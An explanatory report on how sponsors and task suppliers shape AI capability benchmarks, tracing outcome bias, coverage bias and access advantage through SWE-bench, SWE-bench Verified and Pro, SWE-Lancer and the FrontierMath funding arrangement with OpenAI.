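# Who Supplies the Tasks in AI Capability Evaluations, and How Sponsors Shape What Is Measured

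## How an evaluation gets its tasks and where a sponsor can influence them

An AI capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by setting it work and marking the result. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A task has an instruction, any files or software the model needs, and a way to grade the output. In GSM8K, a benchmark that researchers at OpenAI released in 2021, each task is a school arithmetic problem in words, and a program grades it by comparing the model's final number with an answer key. Longer tasks may end in a repaired program or a legal memo, and the grader is then a set of software tests, a human expert, or a second AI model using a marking guide. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the main machine-learning and language-processing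 conferences and found that 81 per cent used exact matching against a key for at least part of the score, 17 per cent used AI judges, and 13 per cent used human raters.

Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and journalists repeat them. Regulators have begun to use benchmarks too. The EU's AI Act gives them a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Two public indices, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the research organisation Epoch AI, together listed 106 benchmarks in October 2026, according to *Harder Than the Task* (2026).

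Every benchmark has a sponsor, who provides money, computing credits or access to models, and a task supplier, who provides the tasks. One company can be both, and can also make one of the models being tested. People usually worry that such a company's model will get an inflated score. But a sponsor can also determine which abilities are measured, even when none of its own models are being tested.

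### From a domain to a published score

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) divides the life of a benchmark into five stages, from design to retirement, and sets out 46 criteria of good practice. None of the 28 criteria for design, implementation and maintenance concerns who paid for the tasks. Tracing a sponsor's influence requires a finer division into seven steps: choosing the domain, finding or commissioning tasks, filtering them, reviewing them, weighting them, granting access and publishing.

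The choice of domain is the sponsor's largest decision. A company that sells coding tools will want coding tasks, and may have good reasons to. A loosely defined domain gives the sponsor more room to influence the tasks. Bean and colleagues judged that, of the benchmarks in their review that defined what they measured, nearly half used a contested definition. "Reasoning" or "professional work" can cover almost any mix of tasks, and readers can't tell which mix from the title on the leaderboard. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues give the example of a test of "general intelligence" that consists largely of code generation or factual recall.

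Next, somebody has to find the tasks or commission them. The main sources are these:

- Existing exams: some benchmarks consist of questions from medical licensing exams.
- Public repositories: SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source software projects.
- Commissioned experts: mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath under contract, with OpenAI's money, and GDPval is OpenAI's own sample of professional work.
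- Users' prompts: on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.
- Business records: a company could turn its closed customer-support tickets into tasks, with the names removed and its staff's actual replies as a guide for grading.
- Synthetic generation: the makers of HaluEval, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safetywashing*, generated false answers from existing datasets for models to detect.

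Most benchmark makers mix sources. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43 per cent of benchmarks included newly handwritten tasks, 43 per cent reused other benchmarks, 38 per cent used exams or other existing material, and 31 per cent used tasks generated by a language model. One in eight relied solely on readily available data. Convenient material has its own biases. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its setters pick numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score on it does not predict how well a model handles awkward ones. A sponsor with a budget can avoid the limits of free material by commissioning new tasks. The sponsor then writes the brief, sets the fee and often owns the result.

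Filtering removes tasks that are ambiguous, too easy or hard to grade. It is likely to remove work that only a client could judge, even if many people do that work for a living. Filtering for difficulty can also change how models rank. ANLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, concentrated on examples that could fool the best models at the time, including BERT-Large and RoBERTa. Selecting tasks because a model fails them puts that model at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in the filtering. Whoever picks the filtering models can therefore help or hurt a particular developer, perhaps without meaning to.

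Reviewers then check that each question is sound and its answer key correct. The sponsor can decide who does this and on what terms. A supplier paid per accepted task has a reason to approve weak ones, and a developer whose own staff do the reviewing sees the answers. Poor review can leave a benchmark measuring the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues describe a medical imaging model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs with high accuracy. It had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by over 20 per cent once the researchers removed the images that showed drains.

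Weighting often happens by default. If the headline score is a plain average over all tasks, each field counts in proportion to its number of tasks, whether or not anyone chose that weighting. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi (2025) in which an average over an unbalanced set of tasks hid weaknesses in the fields with few tasks. A sponsor can increase a field's weight without changing the scoring formula, for example by paying for another 200 tasks in that field.

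Access means who sees the tasks, the solutions and the early results. Public tasks can end up in a model's training data. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. Many benchmark makers therefore keep a holdout set of tasks or solutions hidden from developers so that somebody can check scores independently. This protection is incomplete because a tester who runs a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them. A sponsor's contract may grant it much more access, including to worked solutions or early results.

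Publication involves further choices about which models appear, at what settings and when, and whether to release the results at all. Model developers make similar choices when they report their own scores. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers often cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance, because only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

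### Outcome bias, coverage bias and access advantage

A sponsor's influence over these steps can take three forms. Outcome bias skews scores or rankings towards the sponsor's own product. Coverage bias skews the choice of capabilities a benchmark measures, regardless of who scores best on them. Access advantage is the benefit a developer gains from seeing tasks, solutions or test results that its rivals cannot.

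A benchmark can have one of these without the others. Suppose a software company pays a university to build a coding benchmark, sees nothing until publication, and then finds its own model in fourth place. This benchmark has no outcome bias and gave the company no access advantage, but the money still produced one more coding benchmark and nothing on nursing or bookkeeping. If most sponsors spend the same way, the public record of what AI can do will cover coding far more than other work.

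Outcome bias can arise even on a balanced set of tasks, for instance if the grader is the sponsor's own model and gives higher scores to answers in its own style. A developer may also hold a private copy of the questions without training on them, in which case it has an access advantage but its score is as valid as anyone else's. Or it may study its model's failures on those questions and fix them in the next version, which could help its customers more than its ranking. An outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell these situations apart, so the terms of access matter even where nobody can show misuse.

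Truong and colleagues worry that firms that build private benchmarks, rank models on them and sell access or consulting to the same developers could shape the tasks to suit their clients. They argue from incentives and do not measure whether this happens. Gaps in coverage are well documented, though a sponsor is not always the cause. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Blagec and colleagues, who compared what medical practitioners said they needed from AI with existing clinical benchmark datasets. Most of the datasets did not meet those needs, and the tasks practitioners wanted most urgently had no benchmark at all. The available data and researchers' habits could produce such gaps without any company's influence.

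### How the task mix changes the winner

The tasks a benchmark covers can affect its results. In an invented example, two models, A and B, take a benchmark of office work with coding, legal and clerical tasks. A specializes in coding, while B performs more evenly across the three.

| | Coding | Legal | Clerical | Score with a 70/20/10 mix | Score with a 20/40/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 40% | 77% | 54% |
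| Model B | 75% | 70% | 65% | 73% | 69% |

If 70 per cent of the tasks are coding, 20 per cent legal and 10 per cent clerical, A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 77 and B scores 73. With a mix of 20, 40 and 40 per cent, B leads by 69 to 54. The ranking changes even though the models are the same, every answer key is correct and nobody has seen a question early. If legal and clerical tasks have equal shares, the models tie at 72 when coding makes up 60 per cent of the benchmark, and A leads when coding makes up more.

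A's maker would prefer the first mix and could defend it in good faith, because no set of weights is correct until someone says what the benchmark is supposed to represent. A law firm choosing a model should ignore both totals and use the scores in the legal column.

The example would also show coverage bias if A were the only model tested, because A scores 77 on one mix and 54 on the other. A minister or an investor who wants to know how much office work AI can do would get a very different answer from each mix.

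One remedy is a leaderboard that re-ranks models by weights each user sets, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020). They intended the weights for qualities such as a model's size, speed and energy use, but the same arithmetic works for fields of work. It requires a separate score for each field, and about four in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed report scores for subsets of their tasks. Re-weighting cannot make up for a field with no tasks, because there is no score to weight.

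A different mix of tasks would reverse a ranking less often than one might expect from the invented numbers if models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the rest. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores. But their models ranged from very small to very large, and a big model beats a tiny one at nearly everything. Customers more often compare a few leading models whose scores are only a few points apart, so a change in the mix can more easily change their order. The correlation also does not reduce coverage bias, since two models can keep their order on every mix while both look far more capable on one than on another.

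### What the Joint Research Centre review shows about commercial origins

Eriksson and colleagues write that many benchmarks "have origins from within the industry" and centre on tasks with a high potential economic reward, rather than on goals such as ethics and safety. If that is right, coverage bias is normal in the field and can arise without misconduct.

The review covers about 100 studies in its February 2025 preprint and about 110 in the published version. It started from one well-known critique of benchmarks, followed citations outwards, and included papers that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. This is a sensible way to map complaints, but it cannot show how common the faults are, because a paper that found none was unlikely to be included.

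The review cites two works for its sentence on industry origins, and neither counts who makes benchmarks. Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability, and concluded that about half of those benchmarks largely track it. They mention the suggestion that "alignment" benchmarks mostly capture business-relevant tasks, which is the closest they come to the point about economic reward, but they list it among arguments they call dubious. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's opinion paper on what leaderboards reward supports the complaint that rankings neglect fairness and efficiency, but it doesn't address where the tasks come from. The review also reports that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, but that figure doesn't show who wrote the tests.

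Bean and colleagues' authorship records provide a more direct check. They classed 230 of their benchmark papers as purely academic, 186 as joint work between academia and industry, and 33 as purely industrial. Companies thus contributed to nearly half of the papers and produced about 7 per cent alone. The industrial share among prominent benchmarks is probably higher, since the review leaves out those that companies release without peer review. An author's employer is also an imperfect guide to the sponsor, because a university team may use a company's money or computing credits.

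If anything, the same data point against the further claim that benchmarks favour lucrative tasks over safety. Alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) was the subject of 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks, compared with 5.7 per cent for code generation. But these are shares of academic papers, and a coding benchmark that every developer quotes has more influence than a dozen that nobody runs. Researchers would need a record of who paid for each benchmark to settle the question, and neither review compiled one.

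## SWE-bench: tasks taken from open-source software projects

SWE-bench tests whether an AI model can repair a reported fault in a large existing program. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it at Princeton University and the University of Chicago from material already on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Contributors to those projects, many of them volunteers, had reported bugs, fixed them and written tests for the fixes for their own purposes rather than for the benchmark.

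### How a fixed bug becomes a task

On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Well-run projects keep unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should. Contributors who fix a bug often add a unit test to show that the fix works.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects, chosen from a list of the most downloaded packages. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. They then ran the tests before and after applying each contributor's fix, and kept the candidates where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. They dropped candidates that would not install or run, and those whose tests called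 a function that the fix had introduced, since a model would be unlikely to guess the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to return a change to the code. The grader applies the change and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs other tests, a median of 51 per task, to check whether anything else has broken. The change has to pass all the tests. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

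People who fixed bugs years earlier could not have tilted the tasks towards any AI company's model. The paper acknowledges money from the US National Science Foundation and from Oracle, a software company, but none of the 12 projects is an Oracle product and the selection rules were largely mechanical. Those rules still had a large effect on coverage, as the authors' own counts show for five of the projects:

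| Project | Purpose | Pull requests collected | Left after the first filters | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Websites | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | Symbolic mathematics | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Matplotlib | Charts | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| Flask | Websites | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All 12 projects | | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

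Django, a tool for building websites, supplies 37 per cent of the tasks, and the top five projects together supply 80 per cent. Project size explains only part of this. Matplotlib had almost as many pull requests as Django but yielded about a fifth as many tasks. One in 20 of Django's pull requests passed the filters, compared with one in 220 of Flask's. The filters favoured projects whose contributors link each fix to an issue and add a test for it, and whose old versions still install.

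### OpenAI's screening

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version of the benchmark, with the academics who created the original. OpenAI said it did this to track risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, it treated autonomous software engineering as a sign of risk, and it suspected that faulty tasks were making models look less capable than they were.

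OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened a random 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a single severe complaint was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject a correct solution. Many tasks had both faults, and 68.3 per cent were removed in total. In one of the bad tasks, a scikit-learn user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. To pass the hidden test, the program must issue a warning in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

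OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longer ones as it could and drawing the rest at random. The score of its own model GPT-4o rose from 16 to 33.2 per cent. The developers judged the descriptions and the tests, and removing impossible tasks would help any competitor's model too. This weakens the suspicion that OpenAI raised its score by deleting the tasks its model failed, as any company could. OpenAI also compared results within bands of difficulty and found that scores rose inside the bands, most clearly in the two easiest. If the screening had only removed hard tasks, scores within each band should have stayed about the same.

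The effect on coverage was greater. The developers estimated that 22 per cent of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with under 10 per cent in the verified set. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that Django's share had grown to nearly half, that 87 per cent of the tasks were bug fixes and only 9 per cent requests for new features, and that half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. It attributes the dominance of small fixes to how the tasks were selected. Requiring a merged change with new tests favours small, isolated bugs. OpenAI's screening then made the test fairer to the models but less like engineers' work, because requiring clear descriptions removed the loosely worded requests that engineers deal with.

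### How the launch figure wore out

Reporting a SWE-bench Verified score became standard when developers announced new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and urged others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination (models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training).

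On the first, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Most often the tests required details of one particular solution, and in other cases they checked for behaviour that was not in the description. OpenAI picked the tasks by its own model's failures, so the 59.4 per cent is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16 per cent of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks o3 solved. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had put the share of invalid tasks at 5 to 10 per cent.

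To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on each task over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes that should not have been available to them. Gemini reproduced one fix in full, with line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID. Contamination was hard to avoid because the tasks came from famous public projects, whose code every developer collects for training. A company whose model had memorized more of the tasks would score higher, though contamination gave no company private access to them.

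The latest scores support this concern. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led on 1 September 2026 with 97.0 per cent, followed by the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 Pro with 96.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Perhaps the reviewers were too strict, or newer models are better at guessing what a maintainer would have wanted, but there is direct evidence only for memory. When GPT-5.2 solved a Django task that depended on a setting the task didn't mention, its written reasoning mentioned, from memory, the Django version that introduced the setting.

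Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". The history is weak evidence of outcome bias. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks, but its best model came third on the final leaderboard, within a point of the first.

### SWE-bench Pro and code bought from startups

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to deal with contamination through their choice of suppliers. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, in three parts:

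- A public set of 731 tasks comes from 11 open-source projects.
- A holdout set of 858 tasks comes from 12 other open-source projects, and Scale AI keeps it private to check later whether models have been tuned to the public set.
- A commercial set of 276 tasks comes from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. It publishes the scores and keeps the code private.

All 23 open-source projects use "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This partly worked. When OpenAI ran its contamination check on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

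Scale AI also corrected some of the skew in the older benchmark. It capped each project at 100 tasks and excluded changes of ten lines or fewer, so the average reference solution is 107 lines across four files. The tasks still come from the history of existing code and are graded with the original tests. To make those tests fair, people at Scale AI wrote a list of requirements for each task, based on what its tests check. In an experiment by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent of the public tasks when given the requirements and the names of the expected functions, but 8.4 per cent when given only the problem description. The people who write the requirements are therefore partly suppliers of the tasks, and working engineers rarely get requirements this exact.

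Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 per cent of the public set and 17.8 per cent of the commercial set, which uses private code bought from startups. The models may have been less familiar with the private code, or that code may be more difficult. The two scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The public set served as a benchmark for less than a year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and describes an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 as broken, and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The withdrawal came on 8 July 2026, according to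 *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax. Some of the faults raise scores, because a test that checks too little will pass an incomplete fix.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, because its own models were competing on SWE-bench Pro while it recommended, audited and then disowned the benchmark. A month earlier, developers' own figures collected by R&D World (2026) had put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6 per cent, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0 and its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2. This conflict of interest doesn't make the audit wrong. The faults are of the same kind that OpenAI had found in its own verified set, and its human reviewers were harsher than its software.

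SWE-bench Pro has no single current ranking. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which Scale AI itself runs, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 61.5 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 59.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 51.9, but the newer Claude and GPT models are missing. The leaderboard's figures also can't be compared with the developers' own, because results depend on the harness, the software through which a model opens files and runs commands. Brand and Denain note that a change of harness raised GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23 to 33.2 per cent. According to the software vendor Morph, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had no SWE-bench Pro score by mid-September 2026.

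A newer test, DeepSWE, gives an idea of how much the source of the tasks matters. People write its problems and tests from scratch for real software projects, and the model gets only a short brief. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.5 leads with 70 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 58. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 was ahead of GPT-5.5 by almost 11 points. The harnesses may also differ, so the tasks may not explain the whole reversal, but a buyer would still choose a different model depending on which test they consulted.

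### Ready-made checks or a product to sell

Programming takes up an outsized share of the benchmarks for AI agents, and SWE-bench suggests one reason. Jimenez and colleagues write that a good benchmark needs tasks that are hard to do and easy to check, and that code offers both because anyone can run the tests. Programmers already write such tests as part of their work, whereas a lawyer who drafts a contract doesn't produce a program that can check another lawyer's draft. GitHub therefore holds hundreds of thousands of free problems that come with a solution and a way to grade new ones, and the same method keeps producing more. The SWE-bench team has since released a version with tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages. Where no such checks exist, somebody has to pay experts to write the tasks and mark the answers, which OpenAI calls "resource-intensive".

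Automatic checks are also useful in training, because a developer can let a model attempt a task thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that used tasks like those in SWE-bench this way. A supply of checkable tasks therefore helps developers improve models at the skill the benchmark measures.

The rival explanation is that AI companies sell coding tools and want scores they can use to advertise them. The two explanations predict different things, so the cases can help decide between them.

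The origins of SWE-bench favour the first explanation. Academics built it when the best model could solve one task in fifty, and they cited ease of checking as their reason. Developers also quote scores on the AIME, a mathematics contest with an answer key, although hardly anyone would pay for the answers. If sales had guided the selection of coding tasks, one would expect them to resemble the work that customers pay for. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 advertises a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code, which the model completed in a day. SWE-bench Verified has no Ruby, and only 4 per cent of it is restructuring of existing code. It has small Python bugs with tests attached, which is consistent with choosing tasks because they are easy to grade.

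The newer tests fit the commercial explanation better. In the same post, Anthropic cites FrontierCode, which tests whether code meets professional software standards and is made by Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent on it, which leaves plenty of room for companies to announce higher scores. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, covers the launch of Claude Opus 5 and quotes results on CursorBench, from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier. Meanwhile, Scale AI was buying startups' code, and the makers of DeepSWE were having people write tests by hand. Tasks made in these ways cost so much that coding loses much of its price advantage over law or accounting, yet the money has kept going into coding. Anthropic's post also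 cites a finance benchmark from Hebbia, which sells AI tools to financial firms, so commercial sponsors do widen coverage, towards fields where they have customers.

Free checks probably explain how coding got its lead and why the early tasks were mostly small bug fixes, while sales of coding tools explain much of why the lead has lasted. How much weight to give each is a judgement, since nobody has published what these benchmarks cost or who approved the spending. OpenAI says it made the verified set to track the risk from autonomous models, which is a third reason to measure coding and would apply even to a company that sold no coding tools.

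### SWE-Lancer: tasks with a price

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, takes its tasks from paid work. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The clients had paid $1 million in total, with individual jobs ranging from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. One $1,000 job was to find out why a user's picture differed from page to page.

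According to eWeek, 764 of the benchmark's tasks are coding jobs. In the rest, the model acts as a manager and chooses between freelancers' proposals for a job, and its answer counts as right if it matches the choice of the manager the client hired. Although the coding jobs came with real prices, OpenAI still needed a way to grade them. It used end-to-end tests written by engineers instead of relying on existing unit tests. These tests operate the finished program as a user would, and experienced engineers checked each one three times. For the job with the inconsistent pictures, the test logs in, uploads a picture and looks at it from another account.

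A model "earns" the amount the client paid for each task it passes, and the headline result is the total. SWE-bench weights every task equally, whereas here the weights are market prices. The $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes, and OpenAI did not choose that ratio. However, the prices come from freelance jobs on one website, which leave out most of what salaried engineers do. Treating the total as earnings also assumes that clients would have paid in full for any work that passed the tests.

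Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, ahead of OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. It passed 26.2 per cent of the coding tasks and 44.9 per cent of the management tasks, as The Decoder reported. It earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800 on the part of the benchmark that OpenAI made public, and over $400,000 on the full set. OpenAI chose the tasks and paid for the tests, so it could have tilted the ranking, but it published a result that put a competitor first. OpenAI's money still went to another benchmark of software work, the occupation that already had the most tests, and the "$1 million" in the benchmark's headline puts a dollar value on AI's abilities in that occupation.

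## FrontierMath: problems commissioned and owned by an AI company

OpenAI built SWE-Lancer itself, so anyone who read a score on it knew whose test it was. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and owned its problems, but that benchmark came from Epoch AI, a non-profit, and looked independent. The public learned of OpenAI's role in two stages, in December 2024 and January 2025.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run Python code, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Software marks the answer right or wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from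 undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added later, is research-level mathematics.

### From a pilot to the o3 launch

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, but the full benchmark needed far more money. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI, which provided funding and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. Shortly before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's role. Permission did not come in time, and the FrontierMath paper was released without naming OpenAI.

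Much of the benchmark's appeal was that its problems were unpublished, so developers could not train on them. The best models at the time solved under 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI presented its new model o3 with a chart that showed it scoring 25.2 per cent, against a previous best of 2.0. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

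That came out in January, after a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not been told. More than 60 had contributed problems under confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch would use the problems. AiNews reported that Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, had heard from six contributors who did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. The contractor also argued that people who write problems to measure AI should know before they agree to take part that their work might help a company build more capable models, because they may not want to help with that.

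Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the big AI companies' claims, called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted in Fortune (Meyer, 2025). He wanted OpenAI to explain how much it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

### What the contract allowed

Epoch answered the critics by publishing the main terms:

| Subject | Terms for the 300 commissioned problems |
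|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns all of them |
| Problem statements | OpenAI sees all of them |
| Solutions | OpenAI sees them all, except those to a holdout set of 50 problems |
| Evaluations | Epoch may test any company's model and publish the result |
| Sharing the problems with others | Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission |
| Naming OpenAI in public | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission |
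| Telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor | Epoch was free to do so |

The right to publish is the main protection against outcome bias, because it prevented OpenAI from suppressing a result that favoured a competitor. The rule on sharing gave OpenAI an access advantage, since Google or Anthropic could not get the problems at any price unless OpenAI agreed.

The holdout set offered less protection than its name suggests, because OpenAI had the problem statements and lacked only the solutions. Without the solutions, a developer can't train a model on the official answers or grade it against them. OpenAI could still, in principle, have paid mathematicians to solve the problems, or written similar ones for training.

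The holdout set was also unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score of 25 per cent, so Epoch had not independently verified the figure. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, told critics in January that a holdout set unseen by OpenAI allowed Epoch to verify results independently. A few days later, Epoch's published terms described the set as still being finalised. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on "the holdout set we are developing".

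Epoch's staff also gave differing accounts of what they could have told contributors. Besiroglu first said that the contract barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the o3 launch. According to the published terms, Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Both can be true if the contract kept OpenAI's name and the details of its access confidential, but not the existence of a corporate sponsor. In that case, Epoch was responsible for much of the silence towards its contributors. But even a candid recruiter could not have told them who would receive their solutions, which mattered most to many of them.

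In June 2025, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. This is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's statement that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming the lab.

### The question of training

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but the agreement was verbal. Critics asked why Epoch had not got it in writing. A written agreement would have given Epoch something to enforce if a whistleblower reported a breach, though outsiders still could not have checked whether OpenAI was complying.

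Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have tested each experimental version of a model on them and kept the changes that raised the score. A rival that has to wait for Epoch to publish a single score learns much less from the benchmark.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that the company had done either. McAleese wrote on X that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have tested o3 on a set of 180 problems dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the launch. That date supports McAleese's account but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI could have received some of the problems earlier.

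Epoch's own statements show that the funding was secret and the access unequal. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI trained on the test. The secrecy misled contributors and readers, and a verbal promise was poor protection, but Epoch kept its right to test and publish, and the results it has published since have often been awkward for OpenAI. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they conclude that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

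### Epoch's own test of o3

The first awkward result came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems in Epoch's own test, published on 18 April.

OpenAI had given some warning. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that at the December launch, where OpenAI also published a lower score, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the figure of over 25 per cent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used far more computing power on each answer. Epoch said the gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a better harness, more computing power, or the older set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch used.

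The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a different benchmark, said that every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it had tested before release, according to *Nobody's perfect*, an article on Techstrong.ai. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for cost and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores also differed for the smaller o3-mini. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's staff noted that OpenAI had announced one score of at most 10 per cent and another of at least 25, while Epoch's own test gave 11.

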